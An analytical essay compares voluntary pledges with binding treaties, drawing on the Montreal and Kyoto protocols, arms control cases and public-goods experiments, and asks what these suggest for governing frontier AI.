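Some governments have responded to deadlock by working in smaller groups. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that when the Belém summit could not agree on fossil fuels or deforestation, its Brazilian presidency said it would develop a roadmap on each. Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a separate conference in April 2026 on the transition away from fossil fuels. In Antalya, about 80 countries pledged to raise electricity's share of global final energy use to 35 per cent by 2035. Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla* adds that 24 countries backed a plan to cut buildings' energy use per square metre by 25 per cent by 2035.

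A coalition like this does not need Saudi Arabia's permission, and it fits Hale's theory, in which willing countries go first and make it cheaper for others to follow. But its members can still choose whether to keep their promises, and its target may be less demanding than it sounds. The failed pact contained the same electricity target but did not require the power to be clean, and the world still generates about a third of its electricity from coal and a fifth from gas.

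In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a stricter kind of coalition, a "climate club" whose members impose trade penalties on countries outside it. Barrett's ten-country example shows why this could work. When all ten countries cut emissions, each gains 2, but a country that leaves gains 2.7. If the others imposed a penalty of more than 0.7 on any country outside, each country would do better by staying. The members would have to be willing to impose the penalty even though doing so might hurt their own importers and provoke retaliation. The pledges that governments signed in Antalya contain no such penalty, so countries that stay out can still benefit from whatever the members achieve.

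## Do binding treaties do better than voluntary arrangements?

Many critics of the Paris Agreement want a treaty with binding targets instead. More than 250,000 binding treaties already exist, but the broadest review of their effects is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled decades of research and reached the conclusion in its title.

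### What the research on treaties found

The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. The treaties fell into six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments had intended. In the other five fields, the researchers found no measurable effect, and some treaties may have done harm.

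The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Human rights practices worsened and child labour increased in countries that had joined it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring the treaties.

Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is bad news for the Paris Agreement, which relies on oversight and transparency.

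Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* offers a likely reason. Under a trade agreement, a country opens its market in exchange for access to other countries' markets, and it can lose that access if it breaks the deal. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. If one government mistreats its citizens, other governments gain nothing by mistreating theirs in return.

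Studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, effects were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from the treaty's entry into force, which is when its duties become binding. This is the most awkward finding for supporters of binding law. Hoffman concludes that treaties work mainly by spreading norms while governments negotiate. But a government may also change its laws early so that it can comply from the day the treaty enters into force. A study that measures from that day would miss the change, even if the coming legal duty had caused it.

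The meta-analysis has other limits. It covers 53 treaties, which researchers may have chosen to study because good data existed. Failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties have been studied too little. To make different outcomes comparable, the team converted results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If two studies find the same effect but one has four times as many observations, the larger study's Z-statistic will typically be about twice as large. The pooled results are therefore more useful for judging whether treaties had an effect than how big it was.

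The review's biggest limit here is that it covered only treaties, so it can't show whether the same governments would have done better or worse with a voluntary arrangement. Voluntary codes can fail too. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a World Health Organization (WHO) code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after the code's adoption, most of the people interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant policy change as a direct result.

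Poirier and Hoffman advise caution about new treaties outside trade and finance, which would include any treaty on AI, and add that such treaties are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but an average over 53 treaties can hide large differences between them. Individual cases show more about why an agreement worked, especially when compared on legal force, verification, penalties and the cost of compliance.

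### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty that worked. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of these chemicals.

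The Montreal Protocol's reduction schedules are binding. Developed countries first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later to phase them out by 1996. Developing countries got more time. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members. The change binds even countries that voted against it, and climate negotiators have no comparable procedure.

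Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so the penalty for staying outside grows as more countries join. Suppose switching to other chemicals would cost a country 10, while staying outside costs it 1 in lost trade for each trading partner that has joined. The country does better outside if four partners have joined, but it does better to join if fifteen have. When it joins, the pressure increases on the countries still outside.

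Governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell.

Complying was also fairly cheap. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Since the early 1990s, a fund financed by richer members has covered developing countries' extra costs of complying. Barrett thinks industrial countries would have wanted a ban even without a treaty.

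All four features favoured compliance, so the protocol doesn't show how much legal force mattered by itself. It does show that negotiators can design a treaty to make compliance more attractive, using a fund to reduce the cost of joining and a trade ban to penalise countries that stay out.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set the kind of binding emission limits that critics of Paris want, covering 38 developed countries and former communist states. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in December 2012, shortly before the first target period ended, which left 36 full participants.

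All 36 participating countries formally complied with their Kyoto Protocol targets for 2008–2012. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that only nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland, emitted more than their targets allowed, and that their combined excess was small. All nine made up the difference, as the protocol allowed, by buying emission allowances from countries that had some to spare or credits from projects abroad.

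As a group, the participants beat their targets by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. But 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", a surplus that came from the collapse of communist economies. For example, a country that emitted 100 units in 1990 might promise not to exceed that level. If half its factories close and its emissions drop to 65, it has 35 units to spare without any climate policy.

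Shishlov and colleagues estimate that the surplus would have been a net 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. The group would still have met its total target with either those two countries included or the hot air excluded. With both changes, the surplus of 2.4 billion tonnes would become a shortfall of 0.8 billion (2.4 − 2.2 − 1), assuming the two effects simply add up. Shishlov and colleagues did not measure how much domestic climate policies contributed, so their figures don't show how far Kyoto itself reduced emissions.

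Kyoto also had a penalty. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. But countries negotiated their own targets for that period and could refuse to have one, as Japan and Russia did. Canada avoided the penalty by leaving the treaty. Its government said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign credits. Binding law therefore kept the countries that could comply cheaply, but it did not keep Canada.

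### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It doesn't let governments choose their own targets or leave dates vague. But it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

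The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments that formally look after the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

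The United States kept to its voluntary renunciation of biological weapons, while the Soviet Union, a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke the treaty's binding ban. The United States had renounced the weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and finished destroying its stockpile in 1973. American officials thought biological weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. The Soviet leadership evidently saw more value in them, and that value may have grown once the United States had given them up.

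Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet programme, but this is far from certain. The equipment for making a biological weapon can also make vaccines, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

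The treaty still has uses. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls treaties the strongest governance tool because they place the same duties on every state, so companies can't escape regulation by moving abroad. It argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring synthetic DNA companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. Governments would only have to clarify this, though even that may be difficult in the current political climate.

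### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement shows how long it can take to create a binding duty. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, but it doesn't bind any country yet. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

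Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to be able to access the sequences anonymously. Developing countries fear that nobody could then tell which companies owe them anything, so they would have to hand over their data with no guarantee of vaccines.

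In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom its advisory group should report to. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that they were getting closer to consensus but had not reached it. They still hadn't finished after another round in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

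*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a paper on the WHO's tobacco treaty, lists this kind of delay among the drawbacks of treaties, along with the risk that talks fail or produce something useless. But it credits the tobacco treaty with advantages, including a governing body, a permanent secretariat and influence in court. When Uruguay defended its tobacco laws before a tribunal, the treaty was central to its case.

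### The nuclear test moratorium

Governments have also limited their weapons without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. The American, British and Soviet leaders then agreed to hold a conference of scientists on how to monitor a test ban.

The United States and Britain finished their planned tests and stopped on 31 October 1958. Time reported that they promised not to test for a year, provided their monitoring detected no Soviet explosions. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped. Meanwhile, the three governments negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

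The American armed forces disliked the moratorium because it delayed work on new weapons. *Time* reported that in 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. At the end of that year he declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff again pressed for tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

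The Geneva talks stalled over verification. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would act as spies and discover how much the Soviet Union had exaggerated its nuclear arsenal. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 31 August 1961, two weeks after construction of the Berlin Wall began, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It started the next day, and Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. Its test series was so large that it must have begun preparing while the moratorium was still in effect.

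CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of cooperation between nuclear powers, classes the testing moratorium as a partial success that later failed. It lasted almost three years, which is respectable for an arrangement with no treaty, no inspections and strong military opposition. But the only penalty for breaking it was that the other side would start testing too, and a side that prepared in secret could get a head start.

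In 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because these were harder to detect. All three moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty. Both superpowers sometimes released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, which raised questions about breaches, but the National Security Archive (2013) finds that neither publicly criticized the other.

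### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union made much larger cuts without a treaty. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missile warheads. It would also remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

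Bush avoided formal negotiations because he thought they would take too long. An attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 had raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would break up and lose control of some of its weapons. The two sides' promises were political and neither could verify the other's, but they led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* calls these the deepest nuclear reductions to date and gives estimates for each side.

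| | Tactical weapons in 1991 | Tactical weapons in 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 77% |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 76–83% |

These figures are uncertain because much remains secret. For example, the United States supposedly had 850 warheads for its Lance missile in 1991, but official documents show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. Russia has never published exact totals. The lack of verification also led to occasional accusations that the other side was not keeping its promises.

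Sceptics say both countries would have made the cuts anyway. A study by the American Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive, unreliable and largely obsolete. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have dismantled its weapons in any case because they were out of date. But Pentagon policy officials had strongly opposed the Joint Staff's recommendation, and Bush's cuts went further than the Joint Chiefs had advised. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, notes that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time. The exchange of promises probably made the cuts earlier and larger, even if many of the weapons were likely to be retired eventually.

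### Which feature best explains the outcomes?

| Arrangement | Binding | Verification | Penalties | Cost of compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | National reports and measurements of the air | No trade in the chemicals with non-members | Low, with a fund for developing countries | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Kyoto Protocol, 2008–2012 | Yes | Reviewed emission reports | A stricter next target, avoidable by leaving | Very low for former communist states, high for Canada | Participants complied; two large emitters stayed out or left |
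| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | None | None of its own | Low for the United States, apparently high for the Soviet Union | Secret Soviet violation |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Each side's own monitoring | None | Low, since underground tests could continue | Largely kept |
| Test moratorium | No | Each side's own monitoring | Others resume testing | High, according to the American military | Collapsed after almost three years |
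| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | No | None | None | Low for most of the weapons | Deep cuts |

*The Pandemic Agreement is missing because it has not taken effect.*

Legal force doesn't explain these outcomes well. Two of the binding treaties largely worked, but a third lost important members, and a founding member secretly violated a fourth. Among the voluntary arrangements, the nuclear initiatives brought deep cuts, but the moratorium collapsed.

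Verification isn't enough either. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, so better monitoring would have changed little by then. Verification helps most when a government could gain by cheating in secret, as with biological weapons. It mattered less for the 1991 cuts, which happened without it and included obsolete artillery shells that neither army had much reason to hide.

Montreal is the only one of the six with a penalty that was hard to avoid, and it has the best record. This agrees with Hoffman and colleagues' finding on enforcement. But it is a single case, and cheap substitutes would have made compliance easier even without the trade ban.

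How much a government had to give up to comply fits the outcomes best. It would be circular to infer this from compliance itself, so we need evidence from before the outcome. The Joint Staff had called nuclear artillery obsolete before Bush gave it up, and Russia's emissions had collapsed before it accepted its Kyoto target. The evidence is weaker for the moratorium, because the documented complaints about its burden came from the American military, but it was the Soviet Union that resumed testing.

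Six famous cases can't settle the question, and someone with a different list might rank the features differently. Legal force may also matter indirectly. Governments used a binding treaty to set up the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, fund and majority votes, which would be hard to run through separate promises. A treaty can also require members to give notice before leaving, whereas either side could have dropped its 1991 promises without telling the other.

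### Do states bind themselves only when it is cheap?

Treaties can look more effective than they are because governments choose which ones to join, a problem researchers call selection. Suppose ten countries own an outdated weapon. Six have already decided to scrap it, so they join a treaty that bans it. The other four want to keep it and stay out. Every member complies and no outsider does, but all ten countries would have done the same without the treaty.

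Kyoto is a partial example of selection, since it kept the countries with surplus allowances and lost Canada. Voluntary promises have the same problem, as sceptics of the 1991 initiatives point out. Selection may also have exaggerated the benefit of enforcement in Hoffman and colleagues' results, because governments that expect to break the rules have reason to avoid treaties with sanctions.

If governments mostly join treaties they can easily keep, treaties should look more effective than they are, which makes the weak results outside trade and finance more striking. But repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to improve their image, as Poirier and Hoffman suspect. If so, comparing members with non-members will make those treaties look less effective than they are.

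One way to reduce the problem is to look at the same governments before and after they turned a promise into law. In 2002 the United States proposed that it and Russia each cut their long-range nuclear weapons without a formal treaty, as they had done with tactical weapons in 1991. Russia insisted on a treaty, so the two signed one that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. Corin finds that the treaty differed little from the original American proposal except in its name and legal status. Russia evidently saw some value in a legal commitment, but the United States had already offered to make the cuts without one.

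The nuclear test agreements come closest to a fair comparison, since the same three governments tried a voluntary halt and then a binding ban within five years. Only the ban lasted, but it let the armed forces keep testing underground, while the halt had covered all tests. The treaty may therefore have lasted because it required less.

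## Which features of a risk decide whether voluntary pledges are enough?

Governments seem to keep promises that require little of them, but the damage from a broken promise also depends on the type of risk. If one country in ten ignores its climate target, the other nine still slow global warming, but a deadly virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country may infect people in all ten.

### How countries' efforts combine

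In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. These goods are benefits that people everywhere enjoy whether or not their own country helped to provide them. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces his classification.

Limiting climate change depends on "aggregate effort", the total of what all countries do. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so every cut helps a little and few countries are indispensable. A review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that the world could limit warming without Monaco or Montenegro.

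Eradicating a disease depends on the "weakest link", the country least able to stop its spread. Smallpox was killing over a million people a year when the eradication campaign began, according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article from an American research institute. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and smallpox could have spread again if health workers had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people around them. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the article doubts that the campaign would succeed today. A collapsed government can't carry out even a sincere pledge, so weakest-link problems may need money and doctors more than pledges.

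Deflecting an asteroid takes only a "single best effort", meaning that one country with the right technology could save everyone. That country would want to act even if nobody else paid, so pledges hardly matter, except perhaps for sharing the cost.

Barrett puts the non-use of nuclear weapons under "mutual restraint", because countries provide this benefit by not doing something. His "coordination" category covers cases such as technical standards, where each country wants to do what the others do. He expects enforcement to be difficult for aggregate effort and mutual restraint, but not for coordination and not normally for a single best effort. Enforcement is also difficult for weakest-link problems, unless every country wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs.

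### What 70 per cent compliance achieves

Suppose ten countries each promise to cut their emissions by 10 units, and seven keep the promise. Together they cut 70 of the 100 units promised. If each unit does roughly the same harm, the world gets about 70 per cent of the intended benefit.

Now suppose each of the ten countries has a laboratory that works on a virus capable of causing a pandemic. All ten promise to make their laboratories safe, and again seven do. If each unsafe laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of leaking the virus over the next decade, the chance of at least one leak from the remaining three is still 99.9 per cent, so the seven countries that paid for safety are hardly any safer.

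The result is different if each unsafe laboratory has only a 1 per cent chance of a leak. Ten of them would have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one leak and three would have a 3 per cent chance, so 70 per cent compliance removes nearly 70 per cent of the risk. A weakest-link danger therefore resembles climate change, where the benefit is roughly proportional to compliance, as long as each holdout is unlikely to cause a disaster. For engineered pandemics and advanced AI, nobody knows these probabilities well, so experts can agree about the structure of the problem and still disagree about how much partial compliance would help.

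The economist Todd Sandler uses a longer list of categories in a 2023 presentation for the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Many real dangers probably belong in the list's "weaker link" category, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count.

### When everyone knows where the danger begins

Some dangers grow steadily, while others suddenly become much worse past a threshold. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much it matters whether people know where the threshold is. In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played an earlier version of their chip game in groups of ten.

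As in the later game, the chips cost €0.10 or €1 and paid each player €0.05, but each player had ten of each kind. In the simplest version, each player lost €15 unless the group gave at least 150 chips. Players made the same non-binding proposals and pledges but contributed only once.

If the ten players split the 150 chips equally, each gives 15, which costs €6. A player who gives nothing while the other nine give their share saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss. Nobody gains by withholding their share, so the players only need to agree on a common plan. This is a coordination game, and pledges help because a player who expects the others to keep their word wants to do the same.

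In another version, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the players had contributed, with every value from 100 to 200 chips equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. This brought back the free-rider problem of the later game, because contributing an expensive chip gave the group a net gain of €1 but left the giver €0.80 worse off.

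The remaining two versions also made the size of the loss uncertain.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Pledges per group | Chips given per group | Groups certain to suffer the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 150.9 | 2 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 144 | 155.5 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 158 | 77.2 | 9 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 155 | 79.9 | 7 of 10 |

*Pledges and chips are averages.*

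When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged slightly more than when it was known, but gave about half as much. Only four of those twenty groups gave more than 100 chips. These four still faced at least an 80 per cent risk of loss, and all of them lost when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged, and both failures happened because one player gave far less than promised. With an uncertain threshold, about four in five gave less than they had pledged. The pledges were non-binding in all four versions, so whether they worked depended on the problem they were meant to solve.

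A known threshold doesn't always produce cooperation. Barrett (2013), who worked out the theory behind the experiment, finds that treaties typically fail if avoiding the catastrophe brings too small a net benefit. Cooperation can also succeed when the threshold isn't known exactly. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examines how much uncertainty is too much. In the 2012 game, the limit is a range of about 16 chips. If the range is wider, a selfish player gains by holding back the last expensive chip.

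The line also depends on the stakes. With the full range of 100 chips, a loss of more than €95 per player would make that last chip worth giving. In theory, people can cooperate to avoid a danger they all consider enormous, even if nobody knows exactly where it begins. This might offer hope about the worst risks from AI, but only if governments agree that the stakes are that high.

Climate change seems to lack the kind of clear threshold that would make voluntary pledges more likely to work. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate action, says that campaigners treated 1.5°C as a single danger threshold, although the science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, they had to explain that they hadn't lost. It also says that probably no one can pinpoint when AI turns from safe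 to dangerous. Nuclear weapons have a much clearer threshold, since any use in war would be unmistakable. AI Impacts credits a taboo with helping to prevent such use since 1945, even in wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing countries' incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. Trade restrictions changed those incentives in the effort to protect the ozone layer. To reduce oil pollution at sea, governments used technical standards for tankers, and each country had more reason to adopt the standards as others did.

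### Who gains from breaking a promise, and who notices?

A country that misses its climate target saves the cost of cutting emissions, and this saving shrinks as clean energy gets cheaper. In an arms race, a country that secretly builds a new weapon may gain an advantage over its rivals. That advantage is greatest when the rivals keep their promises, so restraint by some countries can make cheating more tempting for others.

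Voluntary pledges are less likely to be enough when violations are easy to hide. Nuclear tests leave traces in the ground and the air, but the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for years. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is a less clear case. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, says that development happens inside data centres and that methods of checking it are largely speculative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more optimistic about checking, because training these systems takes scarce and expensive chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. Both views may be right about different stages, since a large training run is conspicuous but a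 developer can use the finished system without attracting notice.

The same concentration means that few actors matter, which is an advantage over climate change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. In Barrett's ten-country example, only four countries stay in the agreement, but if only four mattered, the stable agreement would include them all. GovAI researchers quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk* warn, however, that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so the advantage may not last.

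It also matters who has to act. In 1991 President Bush could order his own forces to withdraw nuclear weapons, but companies build most frontier AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) explains that a company pays for its own safety measures while the benefits spread to everyone, so the market is likely to provide too little safety. A company's pledge doesn't bind its competitors, but a government can require all the companies in its territory to take the same precautions, which removes some of the disadvantage of being careful.

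Blomquist and colleagues also describe a more hopeful possibility, which economists call a "privileged group". Some countries may gain so much from safe AI that they would work toward it whatever others did, for example by enforcing standards at home that also protect people elsewhere. But they also warn that great powers acting separately could speed up the race between them.

Pledge and review works by trial and error. Governments promise more when they see that they have fallen short, which works only if they can recover from the failure. UNEP's overshoot scenario leaves open the possibility of removing carbon dioxide later, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread around the world. Some AI harms are reversible, since a company can withdraw a faulty product. However, it can't retrieve copies of a system that other people have already downloaded, and losing control of a system far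 more capable than people might be permanent.

Finally, participants have to agree that there is a danger. The students in Magdeburg believed in the catastrophe because the instructions described it. Climate scientists spent decades building a consensus that gave policymakers confidence, and AI researchers have had much less time. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a joint statement by leading scientists from China and the West, calling for agreements on emergency preparedness and an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The statement shows that Chinese and Western scientists can agree, but it doesn't commit any government. The public may also have other priorities. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Notes from the other existential risk*, 64 per cent of people were worried about job losses and 27 per cent about AI that escapes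 human control.

### Is there time to strengthen the pledges?

The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle is slow even for climate change, which unfolds over decades. The first pledges to follow a global stocktake were due almost ten years after governments adopted the treaty.

AI moves faster, though estimates of how much faster vary widely. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a five-year cycle, the length would grow roughly 500-fold at the slower rate, after about nine doublings, and roughly a million-fold at the faster rate, after about twenty.

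Growth could slow, so neither figure is a forecast. As of May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. A system that can complete tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But even at the slower rate, a pledge written for today's systems would apply to very different ones before it came up for renewal. AI pledges would need a much shorter renewal cycle, or conditions that take effect automatically when systems reach a certain capability.

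### Four risks compared

The table rates how well each feature of a risk suits voluntary pledges. The ratings are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Feature | Climate change | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance helps | Good: every cut reduces warming | Poor: one release could reach everyone | Mixed: fewer weapons help, but one war could be catastrophic | Mixed: it limits smaller harms, but one system might cause a global one |
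| Clear danger line | Poor: many uncertain thresholds | Mixed: some pathogens are known threats, new ones are not | Good: any use is unmistakable | Poor: no agreed point at which systems become dangerous |
| Visible violations | Good: others can check most emissions | Poor: laboratories are easy to hide | Mixed: tests are visible, stored warheads less so | Mixed: large training runs are visible, later use is not |
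| Small gain from defecting | Mixed: real savings, but shrinking | Mixed: little for most states, much for a few | Poor: possible military advantage | Poor: possible commercial and military lead |
| Few actors | Poor: nearly 200 states and billions of emitters | Poor: many laboratories | Good: few states have the weapons | Good for now: a handful of developers |
| Governments control the activity | Mixed: they regulate, but firms and households emit | Poor: private groups could also act | Good: states own the weapons | Mixed: companies build, governments can regulate |
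| Reversible harm | Mixed: carbon removal is possible but uncertain | Poor: nobody can recall a virus | Poor: nobody can undo a nuclear war | Poor in the worst cases |
| Agreement on the danger | Good: strong scientific consensus | Mixed: broad concern, disputes over research | Good: few doubt what the weapons do | Mixed: serious concern, no consensus on the odds |
| Time to strengthen pledges | Mixed: decades, but many have passed | Poor: an outbreak can spread in weeks | Mixed: years to negotiate, minutes in a crisis | Poor: systems change within months |

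Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because one bad feature can outweigh several good ones. Nuclear weapons rate well on clarity, the number of actors and government control, but the test moratorium still collapsed when the Soviet leadership wanted to test again. A large gain from defecting is probably the most damaging feature, because it gives a participant a reason to break even a promise that everyone understands and can monitor.

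Climate change offers less reward for defecting, and even weak pledges do some good. Paris's near-term pledges have achieved little even under these conditions, which is a bad sign for copying the agreement elsewhere. Engineered pandemics look like the worst candidate of the four risks for voluntary pledges. Frontier AI has one clear advantage, its small number of developers, and pledges will probably achieve most while that number stays small.

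### Is AI like climate change?

Writers who liken AI to climate change usually compare the dangers. A 2026 essay in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" because both could cause irreversible harm across the world, though AI might do so within years. It draws on the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong climate policy. That argument is a good reason to act on AI, but it does not show whether voluntary pledges would work.

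*Why AGI is not like climate change* compares the incentives instead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The post ranks each player's possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only you cooperate | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, short term | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
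| Climate, long term | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| AGI, short or long term | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the short term, a country does better by polluting, regardless of what others do. The post argues that this changes as damage accumulates, until each country prefers to cooperate if the others do. With AGI, the temptation not to cooperate remains. The technology doesn't run out the way fish stocks do, the race may have only one round, and rivals can't easily see how far ahead or how careless the other side is. The winner might gain lasting security and most of the wealth that automation creates.

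The post seems too optimistic about climate change, because a hotter planet doesn't remove the incentive to free ride that the earlier article in Resources describes. Cheap solar power has changed the incentives more than accumulated damage has. An important contrast with AI remains, though, because the reward for holding out on climate has been shrinking while the reward for leading in AI appears to be growing.

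The best reply to the post's argument, which the post itself makes, is that the prize may not be real. Suppose a country values a cautious joint approach at 60, sole control of AGI at 100, and losing control of it at −100. If it races alone and has a probability *p* of keeping control, its expected payoff is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 60 only if *p* is above 80 per cent. Racing lowers *p* because it leaves less time for safety work. But a government that wrongly believes its chance is 95 per cent will race anyway, so cooperation depends both on the true odds and on evidence that persuades rivals of them.

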